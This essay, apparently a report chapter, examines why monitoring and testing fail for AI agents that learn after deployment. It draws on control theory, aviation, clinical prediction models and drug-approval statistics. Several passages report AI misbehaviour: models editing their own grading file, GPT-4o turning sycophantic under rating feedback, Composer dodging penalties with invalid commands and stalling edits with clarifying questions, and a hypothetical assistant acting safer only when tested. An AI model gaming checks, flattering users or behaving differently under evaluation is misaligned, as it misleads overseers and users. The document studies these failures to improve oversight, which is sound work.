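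*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents that compares a sliding window of recent behaviour with a reference. It makes this comparison separately for transaction outcomes and for the tools the agent calls. Whether such a monitor catches a slow trend depends on how old the reference is and who may replace it. Marín and Chaudhary have built the monitor but leave measuring its performance to later work.

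### Fixed probes

Overseers can also compare the system against a fixed baseline by repeating the same test. The finance department might keep 24 old invoices, run them through the system every month and compare the answers with those recorded in January.

In July 2026 Qin and colleagues tested whether such probes would reveal that the model inside a robot had been swapped for another. They gave two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 24 multiple-choice questions on matters such as planning a task, refusing a request and telling a forbidden action from a permitted one that looks similar. Both models chose the sound answer to every question in all three repetitions, and their answers did not change when a preamble pressed them to be efficient. A monitor looking for changed answers would therefore have missed a swap between the two models.

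The companion report, *Governed Individuation* (2026), explains that the test questions were easy enough for both models to answer them all correctly, and that the sound answer was always option A. A program that always chose A would also have answered all 24 correctly. The test therefore does not show that the two models behave alike in general, and Qin and colleagues accept that a richer set of questions might reveal differences. Neither model learned during the test, so it is about substituting one model for another and is only indirect evidence about adaptation.

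The logical point that Qin and colleagues call the coverage bound does carry over: a fixed set of probes certifies only the behaviour it probes. Harder questions could separate two competent models, but according to *Governed Individuation*, a different answer to those questions is no longer a sign of danger. It concludes that probes can serve as a tripwire, where changed answers are a reason to investigate but unchanged ones are weak evidence that all is well.

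The fewer situations a change affects, the more likely a test is to miss it. Suppose a new note alters the agent's decision on 1% of invoices. The probability that a random set of 24 test invoices includes none of the affected ones is 0.99²⁴, or 79%. Rerunning the same 24 every week doesn't help, because a set that misses the change once will miss it every time. With 24 new invoices each week, the chance of missing the change for a whole year would be about four in a million, but someone would have to work out the right answer for every new invoice. With a fixed set, this is done only once.

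A probe set may also leave out the situations that matter because nobody thought to include them. In another experiment in *Governed Individuation*, small open models had to repair faulty programs and could edit any file, including the one that graded them. On tasks they could solve honestly, they rarely or never touched the grading file. On the hardest task, after repeated messages that the check was still failing, each of two models tried to edit that file in all 12 runs. A probe set made up of the easier tasks would not have revealed this behavior in either model.

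Memory can also make the probes unreliable. If the clerk corrects the agent on a replayed invoice, the agent may save a note about that invoice and get it right from then on, even if it handles other invoices incorrectly.

### What steady performance can hide

Most monitoring of deployed software measures results, such as response times and errors. According to a commentary published by O'Reilly, a system can meet all its service targets while its behaviour drifts from its purpose. In the 1980s, control engineers were studying one way this happens, and a heating controller is enough to illustrate it.

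The controller reads two thermometers in the same room. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the number of degrees by which each one reads too cold. The controller multiplies each reading by a number, called a gain, and adds the results to decide how much to heat:

heating = *k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂

The installer sets both gains, *k*₁ and *k*₂, to 1. As long as the two thermometers give the same reading *x*, the heating is (*k*₁ + *k*₂)*x*, so any two gains that add up to 2 heat the room equally well.

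The controller now adapts by trial and error, making small changes to the gains and keeping any that hold the temperature as well as before. It rejects (1.1, 1), which overheats the room, but keeps (1.1, 0.9), because the gains still sum to 2. Nothing pulls them back towards (1, 1), so they drift, and after a few hundred steps they may have reached (4, −2). The room has stayed comfortable throughout, so a chart of its temperature would not reveal the change.

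Then someone opens a window beside the second thermometer, which now reads one degree too cold while the first is still on target. With the original gains, the controller would have turned the heating up by one unit. With gains of (4, −2), it turns the heating down by two, and it keeps reducing the heating as that side of the room gets colder.

Engineers call this wandering parameter drift. Persistent excitation prevents it. This condition holds when the inputs vary enough, over every stretch of some fixed length, to test every combination of the parameters. Two equal readings test only the sum of the gains, not the difference. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the established result that parameters converge to their true values under persistent excitation. They are not guaranteed to converge without it, and can drift if there are also disturbances.

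Real machines have the same redundancy. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) studies several robots that carry one object together. Many combinations of the robots' forces give the same total force on the object. As a result, even movements varied enough for a single robot to learn its own parameters guarantee only that the team's average error disappears, and one robot can still be badly wrong if the others compensate for it.

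Good performance can even cause the drift. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) studies controllers that damp vibrations in flexible structures. Once a controller has damped the vibration, it has little movement left to learn from, and its parameters begin to drift. *Adaptive observer and control of spatiotemporal delayed neural fields* (2023) simulates the control of a mathematical model of brain activity. In the simulation, a constant disturbance made the estimated parameters diverge, but the control signal appeared to stay within bounds, so an overseer watching only that signal would have had no reason to worry.

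The drift can end abruptly. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely known algorithms can "burst": the system runs quietly, sometimes for a long time, and then its variables swing widely before settling again. During the quiet period, the parameters drift without visible effect until they reach values at which the control loop is unstable. The swings supply the varied inputs that were missing, so the algorithm quickly finds good values again, after which the system quiets and the drift resumes.

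Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a related slow instability, also a drift, that they said does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. The causes of bursting were more complicated than a lack of varied inputs. Espana and Praly (1993) qualified Anderson's explanation and pointed to the sensitivity to starting conditions that mathematicians associate with chaos.

The purchasing agent's February note about the courier fits the same pattern. Until April, when the courier sends one invoice twice, the note leads to the same payments as a better rule that compares invoice numbers, so counting wrong approvals would not reveal the difference. The parallel is loose because the theorems concern controllers with numerical parameters, not agents with notes. But in both cases the flaw stays hidden because the input that would expose it doesn't occur in ordinary operation.

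### Silent compensation

Performance can also stay steady because a system is working harder and harder to maintain it. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people, was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine stopped responding and then failed. The loss of thrust on one side pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, which would have corrected the imbalance better, so it turned the control wheel to the left.

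In its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next two minutes from the flight recorder. The wheel stood at about 7° shortly before the engine failed completely. It reached about 20° within half a minute and, about a minute after the failure, 22.9°, the most the autopilot could apply. All this time the wings stayed within about 3.5° of level. Then the aircraft began rolling to the right. The bank was 64° by the time the captain disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft rolled completely over and fell to about 9,500 feet before he could stabilise it, and two people suffered serious injuries. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

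The flight is one of the main cases in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989). The cognitive scientist Donald Norman blames missing feedback, not automation as such. He asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably soon have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot made the same corrections without giving any such warning.

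A second case in the paper ended better. In a 1987 report, the captain of a three-engine airliner said a crew member had noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling when it should not have been. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and asked for the autopilot to be disconnected. The aircraft began to roll, because a fuel leak had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance and the autopilot had been correcting for the missing weight.

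Norman writes that once the autopilot on Flight 006 reached its limit, the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act. The NTSB, however, found that the captain knew about the engine malfunction and had more than three minutes to react. It gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The autopilot obscured only how close it was to the limit of what it could correct, and the captain could have seen that from the angle of the wheel, which he did not regularly scan.

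An autopilot of this kind is a frozen system that does not learn. It would have corrected the same imbalance with the same wheel movement the next day, so the accident is evidence about compensation in general. Adaptation could make the problem worse by turning a correction into the new normal setting. A pilot can see how far the wheel has moved from its centre, but a controller that absorbed the correction into its own parameters might leave no such sign. Similarly, if a supplier's invoices get steadily sloppier and the purchasing agent writes a new note for each fault, the payments stay correct and nobody at the company learns that the supplier is in trouble.

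### What better instruments would fix

Moving baselines are a problem of poor instruments, as an engineer might say of everything described so far, and the better feedback Norman wanted would help. A record of January's behaviour is easy to store, and a monitor can compare the present with both January and last week. Somebody still has to judge whether a difference from January is welcome, but they will at least know about it.

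Checking more approvals shortens the detection delay in weeks, but the number of checked decisions needed stays the same. Monitoring something more informative than the error rate helps more. A log of new notes would show the courier note on the day the agent wrote it, without any statistics, provided somebody reads the log and can work out what the note will do. If the agent adapted through its weights, there would be no note to read. When only the error rate is available, the lower bound on the delay applies however good the software is.

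A fixed set of probes misses the same things every month, and fresh probes may catch some of them. Fresh probes do not help with rare situations, because random sampling seldom includes them and nobody can deliberately test a situation they have not thought of.

Hidden parameter drift is the hardest of these problems for instruments to detect, because it doesn't show in the record of the system's output as long as the inputs stay similar. Overseers have to read the parameters directly or supply inputs that don't occur in normal operation. For example, they could warm one thermometer by hand or deliberately send the purchasing agent a duplicate courier invoice. Such tests disturb a system that appears to be working well, which may be risky in an aircraft or a medical device.

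Control engineers can also limit the drift without detecting it. *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) lists several methods, including dead zones, which pause learning while the error is small, and projection, which confines the parameters to a permitted range. These methods keep the parameters from growing without limit, but they do not guarantee convergence to the right values unless the inputs vary enough. Capping the heating controller's gains at 3 would prevent them from reaching (4, −2), but they could still reach (3, −1). The 2026 paper on vibration simply freezes the parameters once the vibration falls below a set level. That suits a controller whose job is largely done by then, but it is much less suitable for a purchasing agent, because new suppliers keep arriving.

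Norman thought any competent programmer could write an alarm for when silent compensation had turned a control wheel too far. But in 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that would detect the next problem, in some other part of the aircraft, and mention it without becoming a nuisance. A language model can now write the kind of remark a first officer would make, but its designers still have to decide which corrections are worth mentioning and how often. Displaying the information is not enough either. In an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, in which Norman took part, the crew member playing the second officer did not notice the turned wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident.

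## Why earlier tests stop describing the system

The finance department tested the purchasing agent on a few hundred old invoices before switching it on. Anyone who still relies on that trial in September assumes that the agent now paying the bills is the same one the department tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues divide this assumption into two parts. Temporal invariance means that a given input produces the same distribution of outputs whenever someone submits it, and user invariance means that the distribution doesn't depend on who submits it. A frozen model satisfies both, so one round of testing can represent millions of conversations until the developer releases a new version.

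When an agent adapts, an earlier test may not describe that agent later or other copies of it. The agent's answer to the courier's second invoice changed between January and March. Another company that bought the same agent has different suppliers and a different clerk, so its agent now has a different notes file, and even a fresh test of the first agent reveals little about the second. A supplier with a thousand customers may have only one test report for a thousand diverging systems.

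Freezing a system would not keep its test results valid forever, because the world changes too. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a model that never changed with one its developers retrained weekly. The typical gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 0.052 for the unchanged model and 0.031 for the retrained one.

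### How a coding assistant outgrows its evaluation

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that learns from users for six months after release, with its weights changing as they accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Evaluators test it before release and find that it refuses to write malware, has only limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default.

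In one scenario, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them without anyone intending it. The earlier finding that its ability was limited is then out of date. In another scenario, users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, saying that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually legitimate and refuses them less often, so an attacker who makes the same claim is also less likely to be refused.

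Evaluators could detect both changes by running the original tests again. That would not work in the third scenario, where CodeBot has come to behave more cautiously when questions are formal and systematic, as testers' questions tend to be. The tests would give the same results as before, even if CodeBot behaved less cautiously with ordinary users. Frequent retesting can make this worse, because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding the copy, provided they can copy the whole system.

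These scenarios are hypothetical, and the closest evidence comes from ordinary training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began mentioning goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. They also cite work in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area also made it misbehave in unrelated ones. Both effects came from deliberate training, so they show that such side effects happen, but not how often learning during use would cause them.

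Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also treat drift through continual learning as mostly a future problem for language models. But they describe a related problem that already exists, because the software around a model can give it abilities that tests of the model alone don't reveal. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. An agent that writes its own skills adds to this software after testing ends.

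Monitoring after release, which is meant to catch what the tests missed, can fail for the same reason as the tests, because developers usually set their monitors using results from the tested version. Suppose the company sets up an alert in January for any second payment to a supplier on one day, because the agent rejects such invoices at the time. From March, the alert goes off on correct payments to the courier. The company has no alert for approvals based on a badly worded note, because there were no notes in January.

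### Testing the path

Testing an adapting system after every change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and differently for each user. They propose evaluating trajectories instead, to map the behaviours a system could develop and how likely each one is, and to forecast where a particular deployed system is heading.

The mapping happens in a sandbox, a controlled environment where the system can learn without affecting anyone. For the purchasing agent, evaluators might run 300 copies through a simulated year of invoices. They could script the invoices, have simulated clerks and suppliers react to what each copy does, or let the copies choose some of their own next steps, such as which supplier to query. Every simulated month, the evaluators would pause learning, test what each copy can do and what it tends to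 do, and then resume learning.

These runs also provide the data for a forecasting monitor. Each one yields examples that link the system's state at one time, *z*ₜ, and the inputs that followed to the behaviour measured *h* steps later, *b*ₜ₊ₕ:

(*z*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁, …, *x*ₜ₊ₕ) → *b*ₜ₊ₕ

Standard machine learning can fit a model to these examples. The monitor would use the agent's current notes file and the invoices expected in December to estimate the probability that the agent will be paying duplicate invoices by January. It should also report how uncertain that estimate is and flag systems that are becoming harder to predict.

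Two benchmarks from later in 2026 put part of the sandbox idea into practice. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave trading agents five learning episodes each in simulated markets. Before the first episode and after each one, they tested a copy of the agent with its memory or skills frozen, so that it could not learn from the test episodes. In one set-up, the agent spent two episodes on one kind of market, then three on unrelated kinds, and the researchers measured how much of the first skill it lost.

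Eight of the nine methods tested lost fewer points, on average, than a baseline agent that learned nothing, whose score also dips at times by chance. The exception, SkillOpt, lost 0.53 points more than the baseline on average. In the worst tenth of its results it lost 5.2 points more, which contributes 0.52 points to that average, or nearly all of it. An evaluator who followed a single SkillOpt agent would therefore probably have seen nothing wrong.

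*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested an agent on one task while it worked through about 100 others, which either mostly helped with the test task or mostly interfered with it. On programming problems, HippoRAG-v2, an agent that looks up its past experience, scored an average of 5.3 points below its earlier result on the test task after a mostly helpful history and 16.2 points below after a mostly interfering one. In both conditions, its average over all tasks stayed within half a point of the same model without memory, so the difference wasn't visible in that average. On tasks that involved using tools, the history made almost no difference to how much this agent forgot.

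### Small differences and separate valleys

A forecast of this kind depends on similar systems with similar experiences continuing to behave similarly. In a chaotic system they don't. A small initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀ × *e*^(λ*t*)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If differences double every week, an error of 0.1% in measuring the system's state grows to about 100% in ten weeks. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, which fails at long range even though meteorologists know the governing equations well.

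Suppose two companies start with identical purchasing agents. In February, one clerk tells its agent that "this courier" bills every delivery separately, and the other clerk says that "couriers" do. Both agents pay the invoice correctly. The second agent then pays another courier's duplicate, nobody objects, and it writes a broader note that covers all delivery firms. By autumn, the two agents disagree about many invoices because of that one difference in wording. Chaos requires differences to keep growing, so a single split like this is not enough, and Pacchiardi and colleagues argue only that chaos is plausible in AI systems that learn. In a preliminary study, Yang and colleagues found that giving several agents the same tasks in a different order changed the agents' ranking.

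The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends not to leave. A ball on a surface with two valleys rolls into one or the other depending on where it starts, so someone who always releases it near the first valley will never find the second.

A purchasing agent that can ask a clerk questions might settle into either of two stable habits. If the clerk answers within minutes, the agent learns to ask often and is corrected often. If the clerk is on holiday when the agent starts, questions hold up payments, so the agent learns to decide alone. It then receives fewer corrections, which it treats as a sign that it is doing well, and it asks even less. A sandbox whose simulated clerk always answers promptly would produce only the first habit.

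Showing that these problems exist is much easier than showing that they don't. Evaluators can demonstrate sensitivity with two runs that start almost alike and then separate, and another attractor with one run that settles into a new pattern. To rule out either problem, they need to know something about every state the system could reach, including states it would enter only with an unusual customer or an attacker.

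Suppose all 300 simulated purchasing agents turn out well. If one agent in a hundred went wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 10,000 customers, up to about 100 agents could still go wrong, and even that limit assumes that the simulated clerks and suppliers resemble the real ones.

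Even when a system is frozen, no finite set of test inputs can rule out bad behavior on some other input. But evaluators of an adapting system also have to consider sequences of inputs. If one of ten kinds of event happens each day, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences in 20 days.

### Alternatives to trajectory testing

One objection that Pacchiardi and colleagues consider to their proposal is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors, however its developers design it. They accept that this may be true but want to find out by testing existing systems and trying designs that might avoid both. One candidate is a contractive update rule, which makes two copies that start differently grow more alike when they receive the same inputs. This makes the system easier to predict, but it also means that the effect of old lessons inevitably fades.

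Another objection is that existing output filters are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that filters still catch plainly harmful outputs but may miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late. A stronger objection is that testers already explore what a model might become by attacking it and retraining it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but they want evaluations to also use information about the particular deployment. They accept that developers already can't test every agent that users build on their models, and see this as another reason for trajectory testing.

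Their last alternative comes from traditional online learning, where researchers test a system on all its tasks after each learning step. They reject it because a general-purpose assistant has too many tasks and too many copies that each change separately. That objection is weaker for the purchasing agent, which does one job for one company. The finance department could replay a few hundred invoices each time the agent writes a note, and for many business agents this may be a better use of effort than forecasting. Like any fixed set of probes, the replayed invoices would still miss some problems.

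### When the measure guides the change

Frequent tests also need a measure that the system is not already adapting to improve. Suppose the purchasing agent learns to minimise corrections from the clerk. The number of corrections falls if the agent makes fewer mistakes, but also if its mistakes become harder for the clerk to spot. The agent keeps any change that lowers the number, so a fall is weak evidence that the agent has improved.

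On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update was a developer release, not runtime adaptation, but it was similar in that one of its new training signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

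Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations gave generally positive results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also went well. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, among other things. User approval had therefore helped to shape the model and then to justify its release. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

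The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick partly because the change came from a release, with a known date and an earlier version to restore. If the model had changed in the same way by learning continuously from ratings, OpenAI would also have had no launch meeting at which to weigh the testers' doubts.

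Composer, which Cursor retrains from live use, is closer to runtime adaptation. Besides the invalid commands that let it avoid penalties, Jackson and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking more and more of them, and without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

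Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object. It is plausible that they would object to a broken command, but less plausible that they would object to a clarifying question, since each user sees only one question and it seems reasonable. The pattern appears only in the overall edit rate, which is useful evidence because training was not pushing it up.

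The same caution applies to Cursor's reported benefits. In a comparison with real users, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The first two figures measure something close to the user reactions that Composer trains on. A model could also improve the first figure by avoiding difficult edits, because easy edits are more likely to last. Jackson and colleagues don't report that this happened, but a count of completed tasks would be better evidence of a benefit.

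### Success that removes its own evidence

Even an independent measure can mislead if the system changes what there is to measure. Suppose the purchasing agent catches duplicates so reliably that suppliers stop sending them. Its monthly count of caught duplicates falls to zero, the same count it would have if it could no longer recognise duplicates.

Doctors see this problem in models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, the predicted drop never happens. Researchers call such a model a victim of its own success because its warnings look less accurate when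 treatment works better.

Suppose a hospital's model gives 100 patients a 40% risk each, and treatment prevents half of the expected 40 cases. The records will show 20 cases, so the model will appear to have predicted twice the true risk. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it will give similar patients a 20% risk. A ward that treats only patients above 30% will then leave them untreated, and cases will rise back to 40 per 100 patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this kind of update "naive model replacement". A system that retrained itself would make the same mistake without anyone deciding to update it.

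*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems to simulate what happens when models are trained on data that earlier model use has altered. After one retraining on data altered by its own use, a model set to identify 90% of the patients who would die lost 9% to 39% specificity, the share of survivors correctly left unflagged. A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15%, so another system's use can also reduce a model's specificity.

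A harmful model can look accurate because acting on its predictions helps make them come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with a certain end-stage cancer. The hospital now treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help.

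Suppose each group has 100 patients, and six-month survival under the old policy was 60% for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group drops to 20%. The usual measure of such a model is the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although 20 more people have died. Retraining can then entrench the harm. In an illustration by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model estimates a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, doctors withhold life support because of it, and the retrained model lowers the estimate to 0%.

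van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the kind of policy they study, that if a model's predicted probabilities match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model was useless for their decisions, since it changed no outcomes. Accuracy after deployment therefore can't show on its own whether a model helps. The frozen models in these examples affect their own evidence too, and adaptation adds the risk that a system will learn from the distorted record.

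The most direct remedy is a trial that randomly assigns hospitals or wards to use the model or do without it. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials can take years, during which the model may need retraining and another trial. Another option is a hold-out group, a set of cases that the model doesn't influence. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside some cases at regular intervals to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. For the purchasing agent, this would take little extra work, since the clerk could handle one invoice in fifty alone. In a hospital, it could mean withholding a useful warning from some patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that hold-out groups are difficult to use for models that predict death or readmission.

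*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) offers a way to estimate a treatment's effect without withholding it from patients at random. If doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 30%, patients at 31% and 29% are nearly alike except that only the first group gets treatment, so the difference in their outcomes estimates its effect. The paper adapts this comparison to models that keep learning and tests it in simulations of heart-disease prevention. The comparison works best near the threshold and tells us much less about the patients at highest risk.

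## How acceptable changes add up to an unacceptable one

Even if the finance department could accurately test every new note before the purchasing agent used it, the agent could still end up far worse than anyone would have accepted in January, because checking each change doesn't limit their combined effect.

One cause is that reviewers often accept an update that is slightly worse than the version it replaces, perhaps because it costs less to run or because their test can't detect so small a loss. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the cases it should, and reviewers allow each update to be up to one percentage point worse than its predecessor. Ten updates can each meet that rule and together lower the detection rate to 85%, at which point the detector misses three times as many cases as at the start.

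Reviewers' mistakes also accumulate. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of passing each harmful update, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% only delays the problem, because the chance still passes one half at the 139th harmful update. Like McCann's figures for monitors, these assume that errors are independent. If all 20 updates share a flaw that the reviewer either catches or misses, the chance is closer to 5%, but a miss lets all 20 through.

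Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two statistical tests, each with about a 5% chance of wrongly showing that two drugs are equivalent. An analyst who tries the second test whenever the first doesn't show equivalence is wrong 5.87% of the time. The increase is small because the two tests usually agree. If they erred on different cases, their error rates would add up, and an analyst with ten such tests could be wrong 50% of the time. The purchasing agent would run the same risk if it kept writing notes that each gave it one more reason to approve an invoice.

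### Bio-creep

Drug researchers worried about the tolerance problem long before software developers did. When an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so a trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the existing one. If each approved drug serves as the comparison for the next, a series of successful trials could end with a drug that works no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

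Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of one placebo trial followed by ten comparisons between drugs. Bio-creep was rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. In one scenario with such a change, the share of patients whom any of the drugs could help fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. The old estimate of the comparison drug's benefit was then too high, so a new drug could match that drug and still do little. In many of the simulations, each new drug was compared with the approved drug that had the highest estimated benefit. Software updates may lack this protection.

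Software makes the problem worse because developers can change it quickly and cheaply. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated six policies for approving updates to a diagnostic program. They measured the program's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They counted an update as acceptable if neither measure fell by five percentage points or more and at least one improved. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end of two of their simulations.

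| Policy | What a new version has to pass | Slow decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | Uninformative | 71.1% |
| Reset | A test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | A test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Tests against every approved version, with a limit on the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
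| BABR | The same tests, with a limit on bad approvals relative to real improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the slow decline, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Under Reset, about nine updates passed, and both measures fell by around seven points. A flawless test would also have passed these updates, because each version was acceptable compared with the one before it.

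In the other simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing them with the original did badly here because the original was so poor that almost anything beat it, including versions much worse than the one in use, and about 42 updates passed. Reset did slightly better than any other policy, so comparing with the last version doesn't always lead to creep.

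Only BAC and BABR allow updates with a proven bound on the error rate. Both count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is outside the window. BABR also replenishes the allowance whenever a version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark. Approval alone doesn't replenish it, because a developer could then keep gaining allowance by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions.

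BAC delays good updates because they have to wait for evidence. In a simulation where the program kept learning from new patients, sensitivity ended at about 95% under BAC and 96% under Blind, but its average over the whole period was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under Blind. With no updates it would have stayed at 57.4%. Feng and colleagues also found that neither policy could control errors indefinitely without large losses, because the allowance is never renewed when the window has no end. They suggest that experts could review the whole system every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automated policy.

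### One allowance for a lifetime of updates

Sun and colleagues offer a guarantee with no time limit for AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no decision. They aim to keep the chance of a false positive, a yes when the right answer is no, to at most 5% for every decision, however often developers or the agent itself change how it works.

Under their method, continual validation, a testing program freezes each proposed version. It then simulates new datasets in many scenarios where the right answer is no. It runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same data and calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's false-positive rate. The new version goes into use only if this bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Because the reference never changes, small increases in the false-positive rate can't accumulate from one version to the next.

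The data have to be new each time because developers can fit their updates to a stored test. At the extreme, a version could match a sound analysis on every stored dataset and answer yes to everything else. Medical developers often can't obtain new data for every update, so Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) propose procedures that reuse one test set while limiting bad approvals in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*.

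Continual validation allows a 0.5% chance of ever passing a version above 4.52%. The gap between 4.52% and 5% leaves room for that chance. The method reserves 0.1% for uncertainty about the reference analysis and divides the remaining 0.4% among all future updates. Update number *r* gets

δᵣ = 0.4% × 6 / (π²*r*²)

The first update gets 0.24%, and the nth gets that share divided by n², so the second gets 0.06% and the tenth 0.0024%. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never exceed 0.4% in total, even if the updates never stop. A rejected update uses up its share too, so a developer can't try again without using more of the total.

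A smaller share requires more evidence, but the amount required grows slowly. An update that adds no false positives to those of the reference needs 1,414 simulated datasets per scenario if it is the first and 4,050 if it is the thousandth. Being able to use simulated data seems to be the main advantage over BAC, which has to wait for data from real patients.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two agents. One decides whether a drug product is equivalent to a reference product, and the other decides whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acted as the developer and proposed one update per round for ten rounds to make the agent more useful. The researchers ran this process 20 times for each of five approval methods. In the table, power is the chance of a yes when yes is the right answer, shown as a percentage of the power achieved by an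 ideal reviewer who knew every true error rate.

| Approval method | Drugs: runs above 5% | Worst rate | Power | Features: runs above 5% | Worst rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 129% | 12 of 20 | 18.3% | 107% |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 134% | 19 of 20 | 81.7% | 255% |
| Stored benchmark | 4 of 20 | 6.0% | 90% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 98% |
| List tested in advance | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 52% | 0 of 20 | 4.3% | 80% |
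| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 82% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 96% |

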